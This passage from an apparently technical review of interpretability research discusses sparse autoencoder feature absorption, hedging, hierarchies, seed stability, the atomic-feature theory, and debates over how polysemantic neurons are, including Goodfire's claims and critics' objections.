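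The child's feature has the opposite problem, a second meaning that can't be seen from its inputs. Feature 1085 fires only on "short", so it is monosemantic by any definition based on what makes it fire. But its output carries both the word and its first letter, so switching it off to remove the word would also remove the first-letter information. Changing the letter feature, by contrast, leaves absorbed words as they were. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter the model gave for a word by switching one letter feature off and another on. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce that pattern, but they didn't test whether it was the cause.

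Absorption also creates redundancy that is hard to count. If hundreds of word features each encode a little of "starts with S", the concept is spread over all of them, though each appears specific to something else. Comparing decoder directions misses the pair in the example, because feature 1085 encodes so much else about the word "short" that its cosine similarity with the S direction is far below Zhang and Wang's threshold. Comparing when the features fire also misses the pair, because absorption stops them from firing together.

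### Whether dictionaries learn usable hierarchies

A hierarchy of features would make a large dictionary easier to use. Someone could start from "sport", move down to "tennis" and then to "tennis racket", or switch off a whole branch at once. Absorption makes the hierarchy harder to find, because the usual sign that one feature is the parent of another is that it is active whenever the other is.

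That sign can also mislead. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined a feature that fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By the usual test it had three children. Two fire on narrower kinds of time expression, but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the time feature was weakly active. Another feature had no recognisable meaning, but by the same test it counted as the parent of many unrelated features because it was active on 20% of tokens.

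Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to detect when the child feature fires and use the probe's direction to represent the child's concept. The parent's and child's decoder directions must both point partly along it. The two time features met this condition with the parent, but the political feature scored much lower.

In the most systematic study so far, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six types of SAE on three image encoders. For five types, they used 500,000 images to link each feature to others that are usually active when it is, and another 500,000 to test the links. The sixth type has a built-in hierarchy.

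An ordinary TopK SAE trained on CLIP contained a shallow hierarchy. About a third of its features, some 2,100, were linked to at least one other feature. They formed 225 groups, each with one parent and, on average, 13 children. The children were mostly narrower than their parents and resembled one another. Only about 80 features were at the third level or below, compared with more than 1,100 in a variant trained to reconstruct each image at several levels of sparsity.

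The activations were less orderly than the groups. Often, when a parent feature was active, none of its child features were. When a parent and child were both active, their strengths were inconsistent, and the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this "soft" absorption, and it resembles the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' small SAEs. Complete absorption could hardly appear in these results, because a child is not linked to a parent that is inactive when the child is active. The hierarchies may therefore be shallow partly because absorption had already separated some pairs.

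Building a hierarchy into the SAE didn't solve the problem. The version with a fixed tree kept parent and child features active together, as designed, but many child features were broader than their parents or had no clear meaning.

These hierarchies are useful for browsing a dictionary, though a person has to check what each parent feature stands for. They are not yet useful for controlling a model through a parent feature. In the variant with several levels of sparsity, a "birds" feature had chickens below it, with roosters, hens and eggs below those, but it also included angels, presumably because of their wings. Another parent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. CLIP learned from captions as well as images, and most of these pictures have the word "pool" in common.

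## Whether there is one correct list of concepts

Researchers count a dictionary's repeated and missing concepts against a list that they choose themselves. If the model represented its inputs with one definite set of concepts, that set would determine whether ten features for dog breeds repeat one another. Redundancy and coverage would then no longer depend on the researchers' choice of list.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a list of concepts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no concept on it breaks down into smaller ones). Most of the evidence on whether models have such a list comes from comparing dictionaries that differ in width, in training data, or only in random seed.

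### New features and compound features

The study tested completeness by "stitching" GPT-2 dictionaries. It added features from a wider dictionary to a narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the added feature carries information that the narrower dictionary lacks. If it rises, the combined dictionary adds the same information to the reconstruction twice.

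Features with no close counterpart in the narrower dictionary tended to lower the error. Of the 1,536 features in the wider dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the narrower one, which had 768 features. One of the 657 fires on "make sure", and its decoder cosine similarity with its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary is only about 0.3. The narrower dictionary was therefore incomplete, but this is weak evidence against a fixed list, since 768 features could hardly cover every concept in a language model.

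Other features in the wider dictionaries are a bigger problem, because each resembled several features in the narrower one. To show how this could arise, the study uses the example of objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two features to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" feature, even though it adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

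To look for compounds in practice, the study trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE has 2,304 features and uses about four for each direction. It breaks a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resemble the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so features in wide dictionaries look like combinations of features from narrow ones.

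However, the parts account for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the rest may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case the Einstein feature carries information that its parts lack. The experiment also doesn't show that "scientist" is atomic, since a third dictionary might divide it again. The study concludes that no single dictionary width gives a canonical set and recommends choosing the width to suit the task, but it leaves open whether canonical units exist.

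### Runs that differ only in their seed

If a model had one correct list of concepts and SAEs could find it, two training runs on the same data should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting values. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

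Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine Pythia-160M dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 on the detection test, although its closest match in the other run was almost unrelated (an alignment of 0.10). Shared features had better explanations on average, but training a single SAE would still miss some clear features that would appear with another seed.

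The overlap also fell as dictionaries grew wider, which is some evidence against the idea that wider dictionaries converge on a single list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way among many to divide up activations.

### What the unstable features have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other dictionaries. They counted a feature as present in another dictionary if one of that dictionary's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer.

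Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This held even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the unstable features' lower firing rate (0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). The two groups also differ in content. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively.

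The unstable features' decoder directions occupy fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and the main dimensions are much the same from run to run, so the unstable features are not simply noise. The stable features may occupy more dimensions partly because there are five times as many of them, but that wouldn't explain why the unstable features' main dimensions recur. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds the same region of activation space and divides it differently. They reproduced the effect with 100 synthetic directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. Features for the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, though they spanned a similar space in each run.

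In that synthetic case, the SAEs recovered only part of a correct list of 100 directions. Plascencia (2026) reports a more complete failure in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, where none of 200 training runs on data built from a known list recovered the whole list, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. Disagreement between seeds is therefore poor evidence that no correct list exists. Some of the disagreement comes from the method, since Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, made runs agree more by solving for each input's feature strengths separately instead of computing them with a linear encoder.

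Features that recur across training runs seem to depend on something the model has learned, which a good explanation score does not guarantee. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, some features had good explanations, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### Crowded features come back more often

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with many close neighbours were more likely to be stable, meaning that they recur across training runs. They had expected the opposite, because another run could divide a crowded region differently. They measured crowding as a feature's average decoder cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable feature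 was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. The corresponding figure for firing frequency was 61%.

Crowding and stability both depend on decoder cosines, so a crowded feature could match the wrong neighbour in another run. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features fire. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation was highest among the most crowded features, so the matches seem genuine.

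The result means that families of similar features are largely reproducible. It doesn't cover near-duplicates, which were rare in these dictionaries. The check also included only features that had a match, so unstable features may still divide a shared region differently.

The share of stable features fell as more features were active on each token, from 64% with 64 active to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Most features in the 256-active dictionary were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. All the runs saw their data in the same order, which probably raised these figures.

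### How much more data helps

More training data continues to make features more reproducible after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference's by 25 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, 2% of features matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

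Even these figures may overstate the agreement between dictionaries. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random values, so runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

More data alone may not remove the disagreement between runs. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. The stable share was still growing, but more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will converge with more data if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions have the same features, but whether all the best solutions do have the same features is still in dispute.

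### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case for a fixed list. They postulate that a model has a list of M directions, probably far more than the space has dimensions, and that every representation is exactly a sum of at most K of them with positive strengths. So that the strengths can be worked out from the sum, they also require that no combination of up to 2K directions, with positive or negative weights, comes close to cancelling out. The three directions at 120° in the earlier example of superposition meet this requirement if K is 1, but not if K is 2, because equal amounts of all three add up to zero.

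Peng and colleagues prove from this postulate and one further condition that the list is unique among efficient dictionaries. No other dictionary can exactly describe the same representations with fewer active features per input. A different dictionary of the same size needs more active features on some inputs, and a smaller one needs at least twice as many. They produced the final proofs with AI and verified them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

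The further condition, "richness", is that every set of K concepts must occur together, in proportions that vary freely. If blue and square always occur at the same strength, one direction can represent both, and the dictionary of nine pairings describes every object with one active feature instead of two. A single direction can't represent both if blue can be strong while square is weak. The coloured shapes also break the condition because nothing is both blue and red. Real concepts often exclude one another, as "starts with A" and "starts with B" do, so richness is a demanding assumption about language.

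The requirement about cancelling also rules out exact copies of a direction, since two copies cancel if their weights are 1 and −1. Because the uniqueness theorem assumes there are no copies, it gives no reason to expect a trained SAE to have none.

A second theorem, the recovery principle, applies to dictionaries too small to hold the whole list. It assumes that each concept sometimes occurs without each of the others, that concepts vary in strength, and that the SAE allows the right number of active features and comes close to the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, the SAE recovers the most common concepts in its training data, and widening it adds rarer ones. On this account, small dictionaries differ from large ones mainly in leaving out the rarer concepts on the same list.

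The guarantee is weak because it covers only concepts that occur more often than a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all concepts whose frequency rank exceeds the dictionary's width. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square of rank, the number of guaranteed concepts grows with the square root of the width. Ignoring the unknown constant, a dictionary of 4,096 features would be guaranteed to recover about 64 concepts. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

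Parent and child concepts need a third theorem, because a child never occurs without its parent. That theorem guarantees features that fire at the right times but doesn't determine their exact directions, because one can move some of the parent's direction from one feature to the other without changing the reconstruction or when either feature fires.

### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models. They trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million texts. The smallest dictionaries used 32 active features, and the two largest used 128.

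The first prediction is that many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. At a width of 4,096, 73% of decoder directions for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69% for Nvidia's Nemotron had a one-to-one match in all five wider dictionaries, at a cosine of at least 0.7. The Gemini results also include reruns with a new seed and versions with more active features:

| Width | Active features | Matched in a second run of the same width | Matched in every wider dictionary | The same, starting from a dictionary with 128 active features |
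|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

The headline figure comes from the width with the best result of the three. Still, the same features seem to reappear each time. If each of the five wider dictionaries independently lost 13% of the features, as a rerun at the same width does, only half would survive all five comparisons. Wider dictionaries also offer more candidates for a match, which may explain part of the difference.

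The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both. Across five training sets, pairs of dictionaries shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, shared at most 15% and usually about 1%. This rules out the simplest explanation, that any method would find the same directions in similar data. But principal components are a weak baseline, because components that explain similar amounts of variance can rotate freely. Also, eight of the ten pairs of training sets have at least one dataset in common.

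Peng and colleagues tested the third prediction, that a wide enough dictionary recovers both parents and children, on three hierarchies: first letters and two-letter prefixes of words, continents and countries of cities, and species from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they chose the best single feature on half the data and scored it on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest at a dictionary width of 65,536 or 131,072. The widest Gemini dictionary also contained chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane.

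### How the letter "a" disappeared and returned

For some parent concepts, recovery first fell and then rose as the dictionary widened. The clearest example is "starts with a". These are the shares of words on which the broadest "a" feature fired:

| Width | Active features | "ah-" words | "ab-" words | "ap-" words | "as-" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
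| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues use pets to explain the pattern. With one feature for cats and dogs, the best choice is a mixture that fires on both. With two, the best choices are "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no single feature fires on every pet. With three, the dictionary can have separate features for pet, cat and dog. The two-feature stage is the splitting and absorption that earlier studies found, and the theory predicts that this stage ends once the dictionary is wide enough.

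But the third arrangement also needs two active features for each animal, while the second needs one. The widest dictionaries had four times as many active features as the narrow ones, so the original experiment could not separate the effect of width from the effect of L0. When Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower dictionaries 128 active features as well, the dip disappeared. The "a" feature had apparently been missing because those dictionaries were too sparse. Chanin and colleagues likewise found higher absorption rates in sparser dictionaries. The new result supports the idea that "starts with a" was a stable concept all along, but it removes the most striking evidence that width alone restores missing parent features.

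It also shows why the theory is hard to test. Allowing 128 active features helped the small dictionaries keep their parent features, but in the earlier table it lowered the share of Gemini directions that persisted at all three widths. The theorems assume that the SAE has the right number of active features, and nobody knows that number for a real model, so a bad result could always be due to the wrong setting.

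### How far the two sides conflict

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. At a width of 32,768, two runs shared 54.5% of their features in the Gemini model and 42% in Pythia-160M, but the Pythia figure also required the encoder directions to match. Under the recovery principle, agreement may fall with width because wider dictionaries devote more of their features to rare concepts, which are harder to learn reliably. Consistent with this, common features were much more likely to persist in the wider of Peng and colleagues' dictionaries. That result doesn't favor the atomic theory over others, though, because almost any learning method estimates common patterns better than rare ones.

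The choice of model may matter too. An embedding model learns to place related texts close together, which could encourage one direction per topic. Activations inside a language model change with every token, and some of their features copy words or help choose the next token instead of describing a topic. The studies that found strong seed dependence used language model activations. Peng and colleagues leave these for future work, so their results don't yet show that such activations are built from a fixed list.

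A matching threshold of 0.7 can count a split feature as one that persisted. In the pets example, the small dictionary's single feature has the direction (2·pet + cat + dog)/√6. Its cosine with the larger dictionary's "pet and cat" feature is 0.87, so it would count as matched even though no feature in the larger dictionary fires on all pets. If the concept has more children, all equally common and equally strong, the cosine falls towards 0.71 but stays above the threshold.

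Comparing activations is a better check. If a rare concept splits into three equally common parts, the correlation between the whole and any one part is only about 0.58. By this measure, at the same threshold of 0.7, 60% of the Gemini features and 66% of the Nemotron features at a width of 4,096 still persisted. This is the stronger evidence for a common core.

At a width of 4,096, 27% of the Gemini directions lacked a match in at least one wider dictionary, and 13% lacked one in a rerun. Some of these unmatched directions may be mixtures that a wider dictionary separates, and others may be arbitrary divisions of a shared region. The theory allows for both, since it guarantees only the most common concepts. A figure much lower than 70% would also have been consistent with the theory, so the result is encouraging but not a severe test.

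Persistence also does not show that a feature is atomic. A compound such as "Einstein" could appear at every width if its parts usually occur together. To show that the model treats a persistent feature as a unit, researchers would have to intervene on the feature and on its proposed parts, then compare the effects.

Features that recur across seeds and widths could serve as a provisional list of concepts, at least common ones, for counting repeats. Counting gaps is harder because it requires knowing how long the full list is. In Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia dictionaries, roughly 11,500 features in each matched nothing in the others, or about 100,000 in total. Some of these are probably different divisions of the same region, and others may be real concepts that eight of the nine runs missed. Until researchers can tell the two apart, they can't calculate what fraction of the model's concepts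 a dictionary covers.

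## Why features take on several meanings again

Researchers introduced sparse dictionaries to undo superposition, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, but some dictionary features are polysemantic too. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition: perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, concepts the model represents non-linearly, and compositional representations that contain no separate features. The loss used to train a language model can also favour neurons with several meanings.

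### One neuron and four concepts

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Bricken and colleagues show with a very small model how this loss can favour mixing. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common concepts, A, B, C and D, and each concept is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off:

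| Neuron fires on | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | A, B, C or D, equally likely | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| A | A | B, C or D, equally likely | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | A or B, equally likely | C or D, equally likely | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The loss is lowest when the neuron has two meanings, although nothing here is in superposition. In this set-up, the neuron lowers the loss by an amount equal to the entropy of its on-off signal, which is highest when the neuron fires half the time. With 1,000 equally common concepts, a neuron that fires for one of them would lower the loss by about 0.008, and a neuron that fires for any 500 of them would lower it by 0.69.

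With two neurons, the model can still achieve a lower loss if each neuron fires on more than one concept. If one neuron fires only on A and the other only on B, the model can't distinguish C from D, and the loss is ½ ln 2, or 0.35. If one fires on A and B and the other on A and C, their combined outputs identify every concept, so the loss can fall almost to zero.

Bricken and colleagues also tested the idea on real models, training some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers concluded that changing the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic.

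An SAE learns from squared error, which makes the same choice a tie. Suppose the four concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a dictionary has one feature and no offset. A feature for A reconstructs A exactly and fails to reconstruct the other three, for an average error of 3/4. A feature halfway between A and B has an error of 1/2 on each of A and B and 1 on each of the other two, which also averages 3/4. The sparsity penalty favours the single-concept feature, because the mixed feature fires on twice as many inputs and has a higher average activation (0.35 against 0.25). If A is stronger or more common than B, squared error alone favours a feature for A.

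This prevents only mixtures of this kind that the dictionary itself adds. If a layer's activations are identical for A and B, as they are in the one-neuron model, no dictionary trained on that layer can separate the two concepts.

### Correlated concepts in a narrow dictionary

The tie also depends on A and B never occurring together. Suppose each occurs alone on a share x of inputs and both occur together on a share y. A feature for A removes x + y of the average squared error, while a feature halfway between A and B removes x + 2y. With only one feature available for the two concepts, the mixed feature therefore leaves less error if A and B ever occur together. A penalty of λ for each active feature reduces this advantage by λx, because the mixed feature is active on an extra share x of inputs. The mixed feature is then better only if y is greater than λx.

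Peng and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an invented word. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by calling the whole scene a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree alone, they would have to add a word meaning "no sidewalk". The compound saves words overall only if trees and sidewalks rarely appear apart.

Their example from a real dictionary is a feature for things related to "transform", in the 4,096-feature dictionary for Google's Gemini embedding model. They rewrote its decoder direction as a combination of directions from the dictionary with 131,072 features. Five features in the wider dictionary account for different parts of its meaning, and these are their activations on four texts that activate the original feature:

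| Text | The word "transform" | Change | Transformers franchise | Electrical transformers | Combined geometric transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of an electrical transformer | 0.165 | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.299 | 0 |
| A question about the steel used in transformer cores | 0.055 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.177 | 0 |
| A question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons | 0 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.032 | 0 |
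| Instructions to shift, reflect and stretch a shape | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

The narrow dictionary's feature detects more than a word, because it activates on the questions about Autobots and steel cores, neither of which contains "transform". Peng and colleagues attribute the mixture to correlation between the concepts. The table supports this for electrical transformers, which activate the feature for the word as well as their own. It supports this less for the franchise, because the Autobots question barely activates any of the other four features. The embedding model may simply place the franchise near other uses of its name.

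A feature whose decoder direction mixes several meanings can fire on only some of them. "How do I change my Azure subscription?" strongly activates the wider dictionary's feature for change, but Peng and colleagues found that many inputs like this don't activate the "transform" feature. Comparing decoder directions would therefore overstate how many meanings the "transform" feature fires on.

Peng and colleagues treat the five features as stand-ins for atomic concepts. These features are cleaner than the original, but an even wider dictionary might split them again.

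### Feature hedging

A dictionary that has a feature for A but none for B can put part of B into A's feature. In 2025, Chanin and colleagues called this effect feature hedging. It follows from squared error, and a simple case shows how. Let a and b be the perpendicular directions of the two concepts, each present at strength 1, and suppose the feature fires exactly when A is present. The offset then settles at the average activation vector for inputs without A. The feature's best contribution is the difference between that average and the average for inputs with A:

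| Inputs with A that also contain B | Inputs without A that contain B | Best contribution of A's feature |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | a + 0.4b |
| 20% | 20% | a |
| 0% | 20% | a − 0.2b |

When concepts A and B are independent, a feature that fires only on A writes only A. When they tend to occur together, it also writes some of B, because B is probably present. When they exclude each other, it subtracts some of B. A test of the feature's inputs would find one meaning in all three cases, but in the last two, switching it off to remove A would also change how much of B the model receives.

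Giving B its own feature removes the incentive, because A's feature no longer has to make up for the missing concept. Feature absorption, by contrast, requires the narrower concept to have its own feature, and it was more common in wider dictionaries. A wider dictionary can therefore have less hedging and more absorption.

### The wrong number of active features

Concepts can also mix in a dictionary that is wide enough for all of them. Suppose concepts A and B each occur alone on 10% of inputs and together on 5%, and a dictionary has two features, only one of which can fire on each input. If the features point exactly along A and B, the reconstruction misses one concept whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.05.

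Turning A's feature 22.5° towards B reduces the error to 0.029. The feature's direction then has a component of 0.92 along A's direction and 0.38 along B's, so it reconstructs A slightly worse when A occurs alone but much better when A and B occur together. If both features could fire at once, the original directions would give no error, so turning one of them would not help.

Allowing too many active features permits a different kind of mixture. Suppose concepts A and B never occur together, but two features may fire on every input. One feature's direction is 0.95 times A's direction minus 0.31 times B's, and the other's is the reverse. Together they reconstruct every input exactly. On an input with only A, the first has an activation of 1.18 and the second 0.38, so each feature responds to both concepts. A pair of single-concept features has the same squared error, so a TopK loss doesn't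 favour either arrangement. An L1 penalty would favour the single-concept pair.

The toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* fit this account because their features mixed in parts of several correlated concepts when L0 was wrong. For real dictionaries, the best evidence is for an L0 that is too low. Peng and colleagues recovered a broad feature for words starting with "a" by allowing narrow dictionaries 128 active features instead of 32. In the original dictionary of 2,048 features, the output of the "ab-" feature contained 0.85 of the widest dictionary's "ab" direction and 0.36 of its general "a" direction. The feature fired on 87% of "ab-" words and almost never on words starting with "ah", "ap" or "as", so its second meaning was visible only in its output.

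Peng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's large dictionaries for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet have the same problem. Features close to a Golden Gate Bridge feature represent other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. A shared component for the region in each feature's direction would explain why they are close.

A dictionary with enough features and a high enough L0 should then represent related concepts with less similar directions. Peng and colleagues checked this with features for one- and two-letter prefixes in the Gemini dictionaries. The median cosine similarity between these features was 0.144 at a width of 32,768 and 0.008 at 131,072. The wider dictionary also had twice the L0, so the comparison doesn't show whether width or L0 caused the drop.

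This work suggests choosing the L0 at which the features overlap least. That should work if the model's own directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular. But if the model gives Alcatraz and the Presidio similar directions because it uses them in similar ways, the L0 with the least overlap could be wrong.

### Weak activations

Even with a suitable width and L0, a feature's meaning often becomes less clear when the feature is barely active, as Bricken and colleagues found with their Arabic-script feature. Interference can cause this even when the feature represents only one concept.

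Suppose a feature's encoder direction has an overlap of about 0.04 with each of 100 other concepts that are present at strength 1. If the signs of the overlaps are random, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.4. A feature that fires whenever its reading exceeds 0.5 would then fire by accident on about 11% of tokens. If its own concept occurs on 0.13% of tokens, as Arabic script does, nearly 99% of its firings would be accidental. But accidental readings above 2 would occur on fewer than one in a million tokens, so almost all activations above that level would be correct.

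The encoder's learned constant sets a threshold that can prevent most accidental firings, but raising this threshold also makes the feature miss weak instances of the concept. Researchers who ignore activations below a cut-off face the same trade-off.

Weak activations can be meaningful. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron for Donald Trump that is weakly active on MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and another for the Titanic that is weakly active on other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. These activations broaden each neuron's concept, but a strict list of concepts would count them as extra meanings. Tools for interpreting neurons can also make a neuron appear to have a meaning it doesn't have. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool didn't detect the connection because it used only earlier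 text.

The estimated number of monosemantic units depends on the activation cut-off the researcher chooses. A low cut-off is harder to justify if weak activations have little effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports ignoring activations between those percentiles when describing the neurons, but a warning system that reacts to every activation would still give false alarms.

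### Goodfire's account of neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had overestimated how polysemantic neurons are. Cammarata attributed the classic examples to weak tools, to architectures that overloaded the later layers, and to neurons that had generalised in ways researchers misread. Cammarata calls this kind of generalisation "recursive generalization", as in the "do it yourself" neuron.

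Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in how people receive these results.

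The evidence about architecture comes from Inception v1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Early studies found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and rated 99–100% of its last-layer neurons as easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In small networks, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds.

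This directly challenges superposition as an explanation for Inception v1, because one might expect a network short of neurons to combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata also withdraws an example from 2019 work with Chris Olah, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. That pattern would help the network only if later neurons recovered the car feature from it, and Cammarata now says none do.

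From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in language models have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Because each side is counted separately, a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each side, could count as two poles with one main job each. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

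Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, followed in November with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that most neurons have a single role, or one that dominates. The exceptions include a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare role for "tornado", which ends in the same three letters.

They then tested written descriptions of the neurons in three ways:

- Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternatives were random text.
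- Simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage from switching a neuron off, measured against the most that could be repaired, when the neuron was strongly active.
- A model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Passing the last test is the most impressive, because a vague description would help little in writing such text. The first test is easier to pass, because a description can miss a rare second meaning and still do well on yes-or-no questions.

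Work from outside the company offers partial support. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, rarely found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Their evidence concerns outputs, so it doesn't show that the inputs that activate a neuron usually have one thing in common.

The one-neuron example of Bricken and colleagues is compatible with much of this. In that example every concept predicts a different token, so grouping A with B is no better than grouping A with C. If A and B instead predict the same token, a neuron that fires on both gives a loss of 0.35, while one that fires on A and C gives 0.69. Cross-entropy can therefore favour both broad neurons and groups of related concepts, as Cammarata describes. It is still unsettled how often the groups are unrelated in practice.

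### Objections to the Goodfire studies

Some critics accept the findings but not the conclusions. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it greatly changes the outlook for interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. *Media Monitor* also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

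These objections don't contradict the 90% figure. A person could know the main function of every neuron and still not understand how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The choice of test text affects the count of meanings, because a neuron can look monosemantic on ordinary text if its second trigger almost never occurs there. In the essay *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the descriptions should also predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The proposed tests include random words, "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to bypass its safety training.

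inneratom-ai questions the sparsity results. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a "router" sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left a further expert, which is always on, untouched. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that about 18% of the active neurons remained, against 7.8% in the chosen experts alone. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

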